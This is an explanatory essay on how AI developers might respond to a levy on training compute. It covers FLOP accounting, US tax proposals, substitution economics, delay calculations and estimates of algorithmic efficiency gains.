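# How AI Developers Could Substitute Away from Taxed Training Compute

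## Compute levies and the ways developers spend compute

A compute levy is a charge that rises with the amount of computation a company uses for artificial intelligence. The most direct form is a levy on training compute, which is all the computation used to produce a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input). Some supporters want a levy to slow the development of the most powerful models, while others want it to raise revenue.

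A developer facing the levy can train a less capable model. It can also aim for the same capability with less taxed computation by improving its training method, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or giving a model more computation each time someone uses it. Economists call this substitution. How much a compute levy would improve safety depends on which of these responses developers choose and how each affects the danger.

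### Counting computation

Engineers count computation for AI in floating-point operations. One such operation, a FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. (The similar-looking FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and not an amount of work.)

For most language models a short rule gives a good estimate of the total. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments about as long as a short word, and its weights also go by the name of parameters. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter then costs one multiplication and one addition, 2 FLOP, as a token passes forward through the network. During training the software also has to work backwards from the error in the model's prediction, to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs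 about twice as much as the forward one. That makes 6 FLOP in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives that token count for Meta's Llama 3. At a hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the developer would owe $6.3 million, and halving either the parameters or the tokens would halve the bill. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the rule counts only the active parameters, so a very large model can take relatively little compute to train for its size.

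Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, covers only the forward pass. This takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 140 billion FLOP per token for the example model. Its inference compute would exceed its training compute once it had processed 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on. A levy on training alone would not tax any of this inference compute.

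### The stages of a model's life

Long before a large training run starts, researchers train many small models to test network designs, data mixtures and settings, and they discard most of the results. This work uses experimental compute, meaning operations that go into research and do not directly produce a released model.

In pre-training, the next stage, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The 6-FLOP rule describes this stage best. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning afterwards. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computation here goes into generating the attempts, which takes the same forward passes as ordinary use.

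Developers also use existing models to generate synthetic data, such as worked solutions or practice dialogues, for training new ones. The existing model's weights don't change during this work, so it looks like inference even though its purpose is training. Finally, developers spend compute when the model is in use, answering customers or working through tasks as an agent.

A levy on training compute has to define which of these stages are taxed. Pre-training and reinforcement learning clearly would be. Using the model would not be, and neither would experiments if the law counts only the operations that produce a released model. Generating synthetic data could be classified either way. Taxing some stages and not others gives developers a reason to shift work to the untaxed ones.

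Faivre and Cen point out that most AI products go through several layers of training, with one firm building a general model and others adapting it to their own needs. A levy on all training could lead those downstream firms to use the general model as is, even when adapting it would have improved their products. Exempting small training runs would spare them, but it would also give large developers a reason to make their own training runs look small.

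### Correcting behaviour and raising money

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets fail when an activity harms outsiders, because prices don't reflect the harm. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax raises the price to account for it, ideally by the amount of harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people. A government that mainly wants revenue looks instead for a tax base that changes little when taxed.

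These two aims conflict, as Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a commentary for the Tax Policy Center. A tax that raises a lot of money has probably not reduced the taxed activity much, because a sharp reduction would soon leave little to tax. They note that the base of a tax on training compute would shrink as training became more efficient. A finance ministry would lose revenue, while for a government worried about dangerous models the effect could be good or bad, depending on whether the danger shrank along with the compute.

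Politicians tend to want both. In The American Prospect, for example, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for an AI tax that would slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme.

A legislature could not calculate the ideal corrective rate, because it would need to know the expected harm from catastrophic AI risks, which Faivre and Cen class as inherently speculative. It would also have to tax a measurable proxy, since nobody can measure the harm directly.

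### What the proposals would tax

The clearest proposal to tax training itself comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky's suggestion of a small tax on each call to a language model through its API, the interface that other programs use to access it. Mowshowitz thought this would backfire. A fixed tax per call makes it expensive to call a small model many times, so developers would try to get more out of each call by training the most powerful model they could. He proposed taxing training runs instead, with the tax rising faster than the model's size, compute and data, so that doubling a run would more than double the tax. Everyday work would then shift to smaller models, which he regards as less dangerous. He also expected training runs to be easier to find than individual uses of a model, and thought that people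 who dodged the tax would do so in ways that he and others worried about AI would probably prefer.

When Mowshowitz wrote, GPT-4 was OpenAI's current model, and he could treat a single call as cheap and fairly harmless compared with the training run behind it. Developers have since built models that reason at length before answering, which makes his confidence about workarounds harder to share.

Faivre and Cen give a more general reason to tax near the start of the supply chain. They favour charging the producer when harm arises in production and is hard to undo, as in their example of frontier models made available without restrictions or safeguards, but prefer a charge close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers have less harmful alternatives.

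A government could also tax the hardware. Mowshowitz mentions taxing graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, either once (at manufacture or sale) or continuously, which would also let officials learn where the chips are. The tax would apply whether the chips were used to train a model or to run one.

Most recent academic proposals have moved towards taxing use instead. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on model tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, the government would get ten cents for every dollar a provider bills. The tax would cover only use by final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The company that rents out the computers would check the token counts, since the AI provider has a reason to misreport them. Irwin and colleagues compare several taxes and rate a FLOP tax and a token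 tax as equally easy to audit, but they give the FLOP tax a high risk of harming innovation and the token tax a low one. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The paper is also about lost wages and lost tax revenue, and for that purpose leaving training untaxed is an advantage.

The exemption for business use comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Bond Case Briefs' *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026) summarises their framework, which separates AI services that people consume from AI that serves as productive capital. They hold that sensible taxation depends on this distinction. They are warier of taxing the stock of computing equipment than of taxing the flow of AI output, according to Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), and they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

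*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published in October by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, is the widest survey of options. Ten of its 34 options fall on data centres, including taxes on their electricity, emissions and gross receipts and a tax on cloud computing. Two fall on chips and other computer equipment, and three on data. Ten more target AI companies and their products, including a token tax and a windfall profits tax. The remaining nine are general reforms, such as a higher corporate income tax, and taxes on automation. None of the 34 is called a tax on training compute, but several would reach training indirectly by taxing the power, equipment or cloud services it uses.

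Bills in the US Congress show the same leaning:

- Casar's bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), went to committee in August. Large AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the tax would fall on a company that deploys one to cut workforce costs.
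- Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising, excess profits and AI usage, with the data that AI generates as the measure of usage, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported in September.
- Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centres and an end to some of their tax breaks, as reported by Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*.

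Kelly's text puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, as Leahey (2026) highlighted. Kilobytes measure information, not the computation that engineers count. A small model might produce 10 kilobytes of text with very little computation, while a large model that reasons at length might use thousands of times as many FLOP to produce the same amount.

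As of early December 2026, no government is known to charge a levy on training compute. The closest US measure is in Virginia, where lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. On December 3, President Trump signed a law that requires eligible data centres to pay the electricity transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Both measures make computation more expensive, but neither charges by the amount of computation. Evidence on how developers would respond to a levy on training compute therefore has to come from economic models, experiments with training methods, and charges and restrictions on other goods.

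### The case against

The economist Brian Albrecht objects that compute is an input to almost everything. A result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should keep production as efficient as possible and tax final goods. A charge on a model's compute raises costs for the drug companies, weather services and fraud investigators that use the model. Albrecht adds that compute may benefit outsiders, in which case Pigou's reasoning would justify a subsidy, although he distrusts such arguments in either direction. He also doubts that a statute could define taxable compute, because firms could relabel their work to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor.

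*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, predicts that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and push investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It also argues that the tax base doesn't need rescuing. It estimates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and nothing like that has ever happened. It considers mass unemployment from AI extremely unlikely.

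Many of these objections do not apply to a levy aimed at dangerous capabilities. Whether wages and tax revenue hold up does not affect whether a powerful model is safe. The Diamond–Mirrlees result, in its usual form, concerns inputs that do no harm to outsiders, so applying it here assumes that training compute does no such harm, which safety advocates question. But the objections about relocation and relabelling still apply fully, because a training run that moves abroad or continues under another name produces the same model.

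### When substitution helps

Faivre and Cen distinguish three ways a firm can respond when a tax makes an activity more expensive. It can do less of the activity, replace it with something less harmful, or raise prices. Under a tax on the electricity that AI uses, for example, a developer might design its models to give shorter answers, switch part of its system to a more efficient algorithm, or charge more for its API. Doing less directly serves the purpose of a corrective tax, and raising prices can too, because customers then buy less. Substitution serves that purpose only if it lowers net harm rather than just moving the harm outside the tax base.

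Whether a substitution meets that condition depends on the harm in question. Suppose a developer finds a training method that reaches the same capability with half the FLOP. If the government wanted to relieve the power grid, the method helps, provided the developer does not spend the savings on another run. It does not help a government that wanted fewer highly capable models, because the developer can still train an equally capable model and pays only half the tax.

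## How a price on training compute changes a developer's choices

A tax on training compute gives developers a reason to look for ways to use less of it, because a more efficient method also lowers their tax. Irwin and colleagues see this as a drawback of taxing FLOP, since a provider whose model becomes more efficient pays less tax even though the model displaces as much economic value as before. How hard developers look for savings depends on how much a saving is worth and what other options they have.

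### Three responses

A developer's quickest response is to train a smaller model or use less data, and accept a weaker result. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, work out a simple version of this for the computation a company uses to run its models. The company's error rate falls as it uses more FLOP, but each FLOP costs money. Adding a permit price to that cost always reduces the number of FLOP the company chooses to use. Bornstein and Bedi present this as an incentive for efficiency, but in their equations the company computes less and accepts more errors without becoming more efficient. They left training out of their scheme because they feared that a cap on all development would harm research.

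A developer can also switch to another method it already knows. At any time, several methods can reach roughly the same performance, and a tax can change which is cheapest. For example, a developer might pay staff to clean its training data more carefully instead of training on more data. It doesn't have to discover anything new, so it can make the switch by the next training run.

The slowest response is to invent new technology. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. What inventors try to save depends on what the government taxes. Faivre and Cen, for example, expect a tax on reserved grid capacity to encourage steadier demand for electricity. A tax on FLOP would reward only methods that need fewer operations, so a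 chip that did the same operations with less power would not reduce the tax.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) distinguishes two forces that steer research. The price effect draws inventors towards scarce, expensive inputs, while the market size effect draws them towards abundant ones, because an improvement there has more uses. For an AI developer, both effects show up in the training bill. A method that saves 1% of training compute is worth 1% of what the developer pays for that compute, including tax. The tax increases this bill by raising the price of compute, but reduces it by leading the developer to train less. If a very high tax made a company give up most of its training, the company would also lose most of its reason to study how to train efficiently.

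### How easily one input replaces another

Economists describe how readily a firm swaps inputs with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). For training compute T and research R, it is

σ = −(% change in the ratio T/R) ÷ (% change in the price of T relative to R)

for small changes. If σ is 0, the firm needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, and a tax cannot shift the mix. If σ is 1, a doubling of the relative price halves the ratio, and the firm goes on spending the same share of its budget on each input. If σ is 2, the ratio falls to a quarter, and the share of the budget that goes to the taxed input shrinks.

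The nearest estimates concern a different pair of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how AI companies trade off research compute against staff. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which computation became far cheaper relative to wages. They fitted the equation

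ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

and found σ = 2.58, which means that companies can swap the two easily. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so that each experiment takes more compute as models grow. This gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that companies can hardly swap them at all.

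The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a 2024 report about OpenAI. If the true ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Which version is right matters for a levy that also covers experiments, because developers could avoid it by hiring more people only if people's work can replace some experiments.

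### The cheapest way to reach a given capability

A small model shows how a developer might divide its money between research and training. Suppose capability depends only on A × T, often called effective compute, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling either one then has the same effect. The developer buys efficiency with research spending R:

A = k × R^a

Here k is a constant, and a measures how productive research is: 1% more research spending raises efficiency by about a%. If a unit of training compute costs p before tax and the tax rate is t, the total cost is

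R + (1 + t) × p × T

Now suppose the developer wants to keep A × T fixed while using 1% less training compute. It needs 1% more efficiency, which takes 1/a% more research. The step saves 1% of the tax-inclusive training bill and costs 1/a% of R. Such steps pay off until the saving and the cost are equal, at which point

R = a × (1 + t) × p × T

Research spending therefore equals a times the training bill, including the tax. Since A × T is also fixed, a tax multiplies research spending by (1 + t)^(1/(1 + a)) and training compute by (1 + t)^(−a/(1 + a)).

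*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of 1 for a, the return to research, because in its preferred figures algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. With a = 1, a developer that spends 100 on training also spends 100 on research. At the same capability, a 100% tax on training compute raises research by 41%, cuts training compute by 29%, and raises the total cost from 200 to 283.

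Most of the extra cost is the 71 that the government collects in tax. The research and computation themselves cost 212, only 12 more than before. These results depend on the value of a. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put a at about 2. The same tax would then cut training compute by 37% and raise the total cost by only 26%. With a = 0.5, training compute would fall by 21% and the total cost would rise by 59%. In each case the ratio of training compute to research halves when the tax doubles the price, which means the model assumes σ = 1.

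The model also lets efficiency adjust immediately. In reality, more research makes efficiency grow faster, so the gain builds up over time. In the first months of a levy, a developer could do little except train less or switch to methods it already had.

A more serious problem is the assumption that efficiency can always replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. They offer an extreme alternative in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency (A), so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Under this formula, a developer that started with A and T equal and cut its training compute by 29% would lose half its capability, and better algorithms could not restore it.

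Still, developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a lasting shortage of compute, developers might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. That would be induced innovation of the kind Hicks described.

### Lowering the target

A developer that keeps its capability target has to spend 83 more for every 200 it used to spend. Many would weigh that cost against what the extra capability earns and choose a lower target. The table shows some possible outcomes under the same 100% tax, with a = 1.

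| | No levy | Levy, same capability | Levy, spending rises to 240 | Levy, same spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 100 | 141 | 120 | 100 |
| Training compute, before tax | 100 | 71 | 60 | 50 |
| Tax | 0 | 71 | 60 | 50 |
| Total cost | 200 | 283 | 240 | 200 |
| Effective compute (A × T) | 100 | 100 | 72 | 50 |

In the model, a developer with a fixed budget does no extra research. It halves its training compute and accepts half the effective compute. All of the additional research comes from developers willing to spend more to protect their position. A levy would therefore increase innovation more at companies with rich backers and close rivals than at companies short of money.

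Halving a developer's effective compute would set it back only modestly, because capability rises slowly with compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts scores from many tests on one scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on this index each time its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so halving effective compute would lower its score by about 4.5 points. The best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. At that rate, 4.5 points is about four months of progress.

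### A delay of about six months

A similar delay appears in compute budgets. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to training budgets. Suppose that the training compute a developer can afford grows fourfold a year from a starting amount T₀, and that a levy halves what its money buys. After s years it can afford

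½ × T₀ × 4^s = T₀ × 4^(s − 0.5)

because the square root of 4 is 2. The developer reaches every level of compute six months later than it would have done. Its compute still grows fourfold a year, so the delay never gets any longer.

The delay in years is ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g), where t is the levy rate and g is the yearly growth factor of training compute. A 10% levy would cause a delay of less than four weeks if compute grew fourfold a year. A 100% levy would cause a delay of about five months if compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models since 2020. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the computing power of newly sold AI chips, the delay from a 100% levy would be nine months.

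A government would have to keep raising the tax rate to slow the growth itself. Cutting growth from fourfold to threefold a year would mean raising the tax-inclusive price by a third every year, so the tax would go from 33% in the first year to about 320% in the fifth. Mowshowitz's proposal, in which the tax rises faster than the size of the run, would do some of this automatically. If doubling a run also doubled the tax-inclusive price of each FLOP, the cost of the run would quadruple, and a budget growing fourfold a year would buy only twice as much compute each year.

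The calculation assumes that a levy would not change how fast budgets grow, but it might. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the compute to train still better models. A levy that took money out of this loop could also slow later growth. However, most of the money that AI companies spend comes from outside investors rather than customers, so the effect would depend on whether the levy changed investors' expectations.

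### How strong the incentive would be

A tax on final training runs, the ones that produce released models, would miss most of what developers spend on compute for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that these runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs.

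These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or engineers look for bugs. The estimates are also uncertain. Excluding MiniMax's video models, for example, would lower its share to about 12%.

Even so, a levy limited to final runs would add little to a large company's expenses. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute. If final runs took a tenth of that compute, as they did at OpenAI, a 100% levy on them would have added about $0.4 billion, or 4%, to Anthropic's expenses before the company changed its behavior in response. The same levy would have added about 10% to MiniMax's expenses. A 100% levy on all R&D compute would have added 42% to Anthropic's.

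OpenAI's figures also fit the cost model badly. The model assumes that research spending equals *a* times the training bill. Other R&D compute cost nine times as much as final runs, so *a* would have to be at least 9, far above the estimate of about 1. The most likely explanation is that the rule describes research for a single training run, whereas a company's research serves many models, including ones it will train years later.

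A compute-saving method found today will save tax on every later run that uses it, and those runs are likely to be much larger, so the incentive to find one is stronger than it would appear from one year's tax bill. Developers would put the most effort into saving compute if they expected the tax to last, and much less if they expected the next government to repeal it.

The developer's response also depends on whether the levy covers experiments. If research consisted entirely of computation and the levy covered it at the same rate as training, the price of both would rise by the same proportion, and the developer in the worked example would have no reason to shift from one to the other. Keeping the same capability would then cost 400 instead of 283.

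### What remains after repeal

Cunningham and colleagues treat algorithmic efficiency as a stock of knowledge that grows with each discovery. If a levy were repealed, a company that had trained less because of it could soon return to larger runs, and it would still have the methods it had found in the meantime. In the worked example, efficiency rises by 41% under the levy, so if the developer went back to spending 100 on untaxed training compute, it would have 41% more effective compute than before the levy.

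This probably overstates the gain. Without the levy, some of the researchers who looked for ways to save compute would have improved models in other ways, and someone might have found the same methods a little later. Still, a temporary levy could leave developers with more capable models than they would have had otherwise.

Companies that never paid the levy could use the discoveries too. Denain and Wu list several ways ideas spread. Researchers publish them or talk about them, and competitors train on a leading model's outputs or study its behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. Bornstein and Bedi note that large companies routinely apply published academic research at a greater scale.

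If followers can skip much of the experimenting, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, so the spending figures are weak evidence of how much followers save.

### Efficiency and total spending

Across the AI industry, better methods have so far come with much more training compute, rather than less as in the worked example. An essay from Epoch AI argues that demand for AI chips would rise, not fall as many commentators expected, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. The compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training had been falling by about two-thirds a year, yet spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold.

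The essay gives two reasons. First, better algorithms make a large training run more attractive because the same money buys a more capable model. Second, they make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use them in place of other things, including human labour. If customers switch readily enough (an elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods above 1), AI's share of the economy's spending rises as AI gets cheaper.

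This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption of it. The paradox isn't a general law, and according to the essay, most studies of modern energy markets find that the extra use is too small to cancel the saving. In computing, US spending grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000 as prices collapsed, then shrank as a share once most buyers had what they needed. The essay predicts that AI will avoid this saturation if it can take over a large part of human work.

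The AI figures refute the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. But efficiency may not have caused the increase in spending, because investors had other reasons to buy chips, such as the success of ChatGPT.

When a developer that pays the tax responds by becoming more efficient, the efficiency gains cannot cause a rebound in its compute use. The developer could have done the same research before the tax, but chose not to because the research cost more than it saved. Reaching the same capability now costs 283 instead of 200, so the developer has no reason to aim higher. Its training bill, including the tax, rises from 100 to 141 even though it performs 29% fewer operations, so statistics on spending alone could make the tax look like a failure.

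Some efficiency gains would happen even without the levy. If efficiency triples every year, it offsets a doubled price in less than eight months, and the rebound then continues from a lower starting point. A fixed-rate levy would leave total training compute lower than it would otherwise have been, but still growing. Growth would stop only if the rate rose every year or demand for AI levelled off.

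Discoveries shared among developers would weaken the levy further. In the worked example, ideas from other companies would have to double what a taxed developer achieves with each unit of research and training before capability cost it as little as it did before the levy. Developers outside the levy save money from the first useful idea they copy, because their price of compute has not risen. The rebound applies to them in full, so they may end up using more training compute as a result of their taxed competitors' efficiency improvements.

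## More capability from each unit of training compute

Even without a tax, developers have for years been finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. How much of a tax they could offset this way depends on how fast new methods appear and whether those methods still help when training runs get smaller.

### Measuring an improvement

Researchers describe a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Performance here usually means the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of scale. If the old method uses C FLOP, the gain f(C) is the number that makes this true:

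loss of old method with C FLOP = loss of new method with C ÷ f(C) FLOP

If f(10²⁴) is 2, a developer that used to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP can train an equally good one with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and pay half as much tax.

Some methods have the same gain at every scale. For others, the gain might be 5 in a small run and 50 in a large one, so a single figure is not very informative unless it comes with the amount of compute it applies to. The gain is undefined if the old method stops improving at a level that the new method exceeds, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one.

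### Where the gains come from

A model's architecture is the pattern of calculations that turns its input into a prediction. The biggest change in recent history was the move to the Transformer, a 2017 design that underlies most of today's language models. The leading design before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Many smaller changes followed the Transformer, such as new ways of encoding each token's position in the text.

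Sparse models, such as the mixture-of-experts models described earlier, save compute by using only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain is about twofold, based on other published work. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and a better one lets training reach the same loss in fewer steps.

Better data can also replace compute. Developers filter web text, adjust the mix of subjects and add synthetic examples of the skills they want. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suspects that data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ enough to explain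 a gain that large. Developers pay heavily for data. Surge AI, which sells it, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. A developer that buys better data from human experts saves FLOP without using any taxed input.

Lower numerical precision saves money without reducing FLOP. Chips work faster when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, but they still perform the same number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues list FlashAttention, which rearranges how a chip moves data through its memory, among the advances that save time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Such savings would reduce what a developer owes under a levy on hours of chip use, but not under a levy on FLOP.

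### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models by Ho and colleagues. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by about two-thirds a year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency. Later estimates are mostly higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker for a gain of 3.5 times a year across all stages of training, though Epoch AI's essay lists the same paper's estimate as 3. Another 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found 6 times a year, and Scher's best guess that year was 20. In his February 2026 essay, Ho settled on about 10 times a year, including post-training.

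The table converts each estimate into the time a developer would need to make up for halving its training compute. If a developer cuts its compute by a factor x and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, making up for the cut takes ln(x) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range given | Time to offset a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 7.6 months |
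| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 4.6 months |
| Scher (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI (February 2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 3.6 months |

A larger cut in training compute takes longer to offset. A developer that cut its compute by 90% would need 22 months if training efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, or 12 months if it grew 10-fold a year.

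Most of these improvements would have arrived without a levy, however. Efficiency gains return the developer to its starting point after seven months, but without the levy it would have advanced in that time. If its training compute would have grown fourfold a year and its efficiency 3.5-fold, its effective compute (efficiency times training compute) would have grown 14-fold a year. A levy that halves its training compute then delays it by about three months at every level of capability, compared with six months when counting training compute alone. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the delay is little more than two months. The levy would shorten the delay further only if it made efficiency grow faster than it otherwise would.

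All of these rates are uncertain. One way to estimate them is to track how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability, but few models have both a known capability and a known amount of training compute. The results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would be a gain of 244 million times if that pace lasted a year. Epoch AI derives a more plausible rate of 2 to 5 times a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but did far better on a test of general knowledge.

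The other approach, used in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the 3.5-times estimate, objected that this assumption could have badly distorted the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating, but still expects gains of several times a year because different methods and individual cases support that estimate.

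### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

New figures from OpenAI suggest that pre-training has recently been improving much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the loss after pre-training of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

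Loss falls both when developers use more compute and when they use it more efficiently, so the curve alone does not show how much efficiency improved. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests an explanation that does not require research to have sped up sharply. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. The commenter presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

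If it is right, repealing a tax on training compute could produce a similar fall in loss, because developers would return to large runs with the methods they had collected while the tax was in force.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), points out that loss also does not measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Conversely, two indices of capability did not rise any faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, and METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to *METR föreslår förklaring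 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The sharp fall in loss is therefore weak evidence that developers can now offset a levy seven times as fast.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The yearly rates come from developers whose training runs kept getting larger. A tax would make runs smaller, or at least slow their growth, so it matters whether the same methods would have helped with less compute.

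Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly. They set out to explain the total gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They trained small Transformers with different optimisers, learning-rate schedules, normalisation methods, position encodings and activation functions (the simple formulas that let a network learn more than straight-line relationships). They recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

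Most changes gained less than a factor of 2, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. All the changes combined, including the switch from the LSTM, gained a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then added estimates from other work for methods they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

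To look for the rest, they trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, an older version with four later improvements reversed, and an LSTM. They assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9 on this text, because language is never fully predictable. Above that floor, the best loss for a given amount of compute closely followed

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each design. A higher b means that extra compute lowers the loss faster. They found b = 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements help about equally at every scale. The LSTM keeps falling further behind. To get within 3.4 of the floor it needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to get within 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. On these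 curves the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

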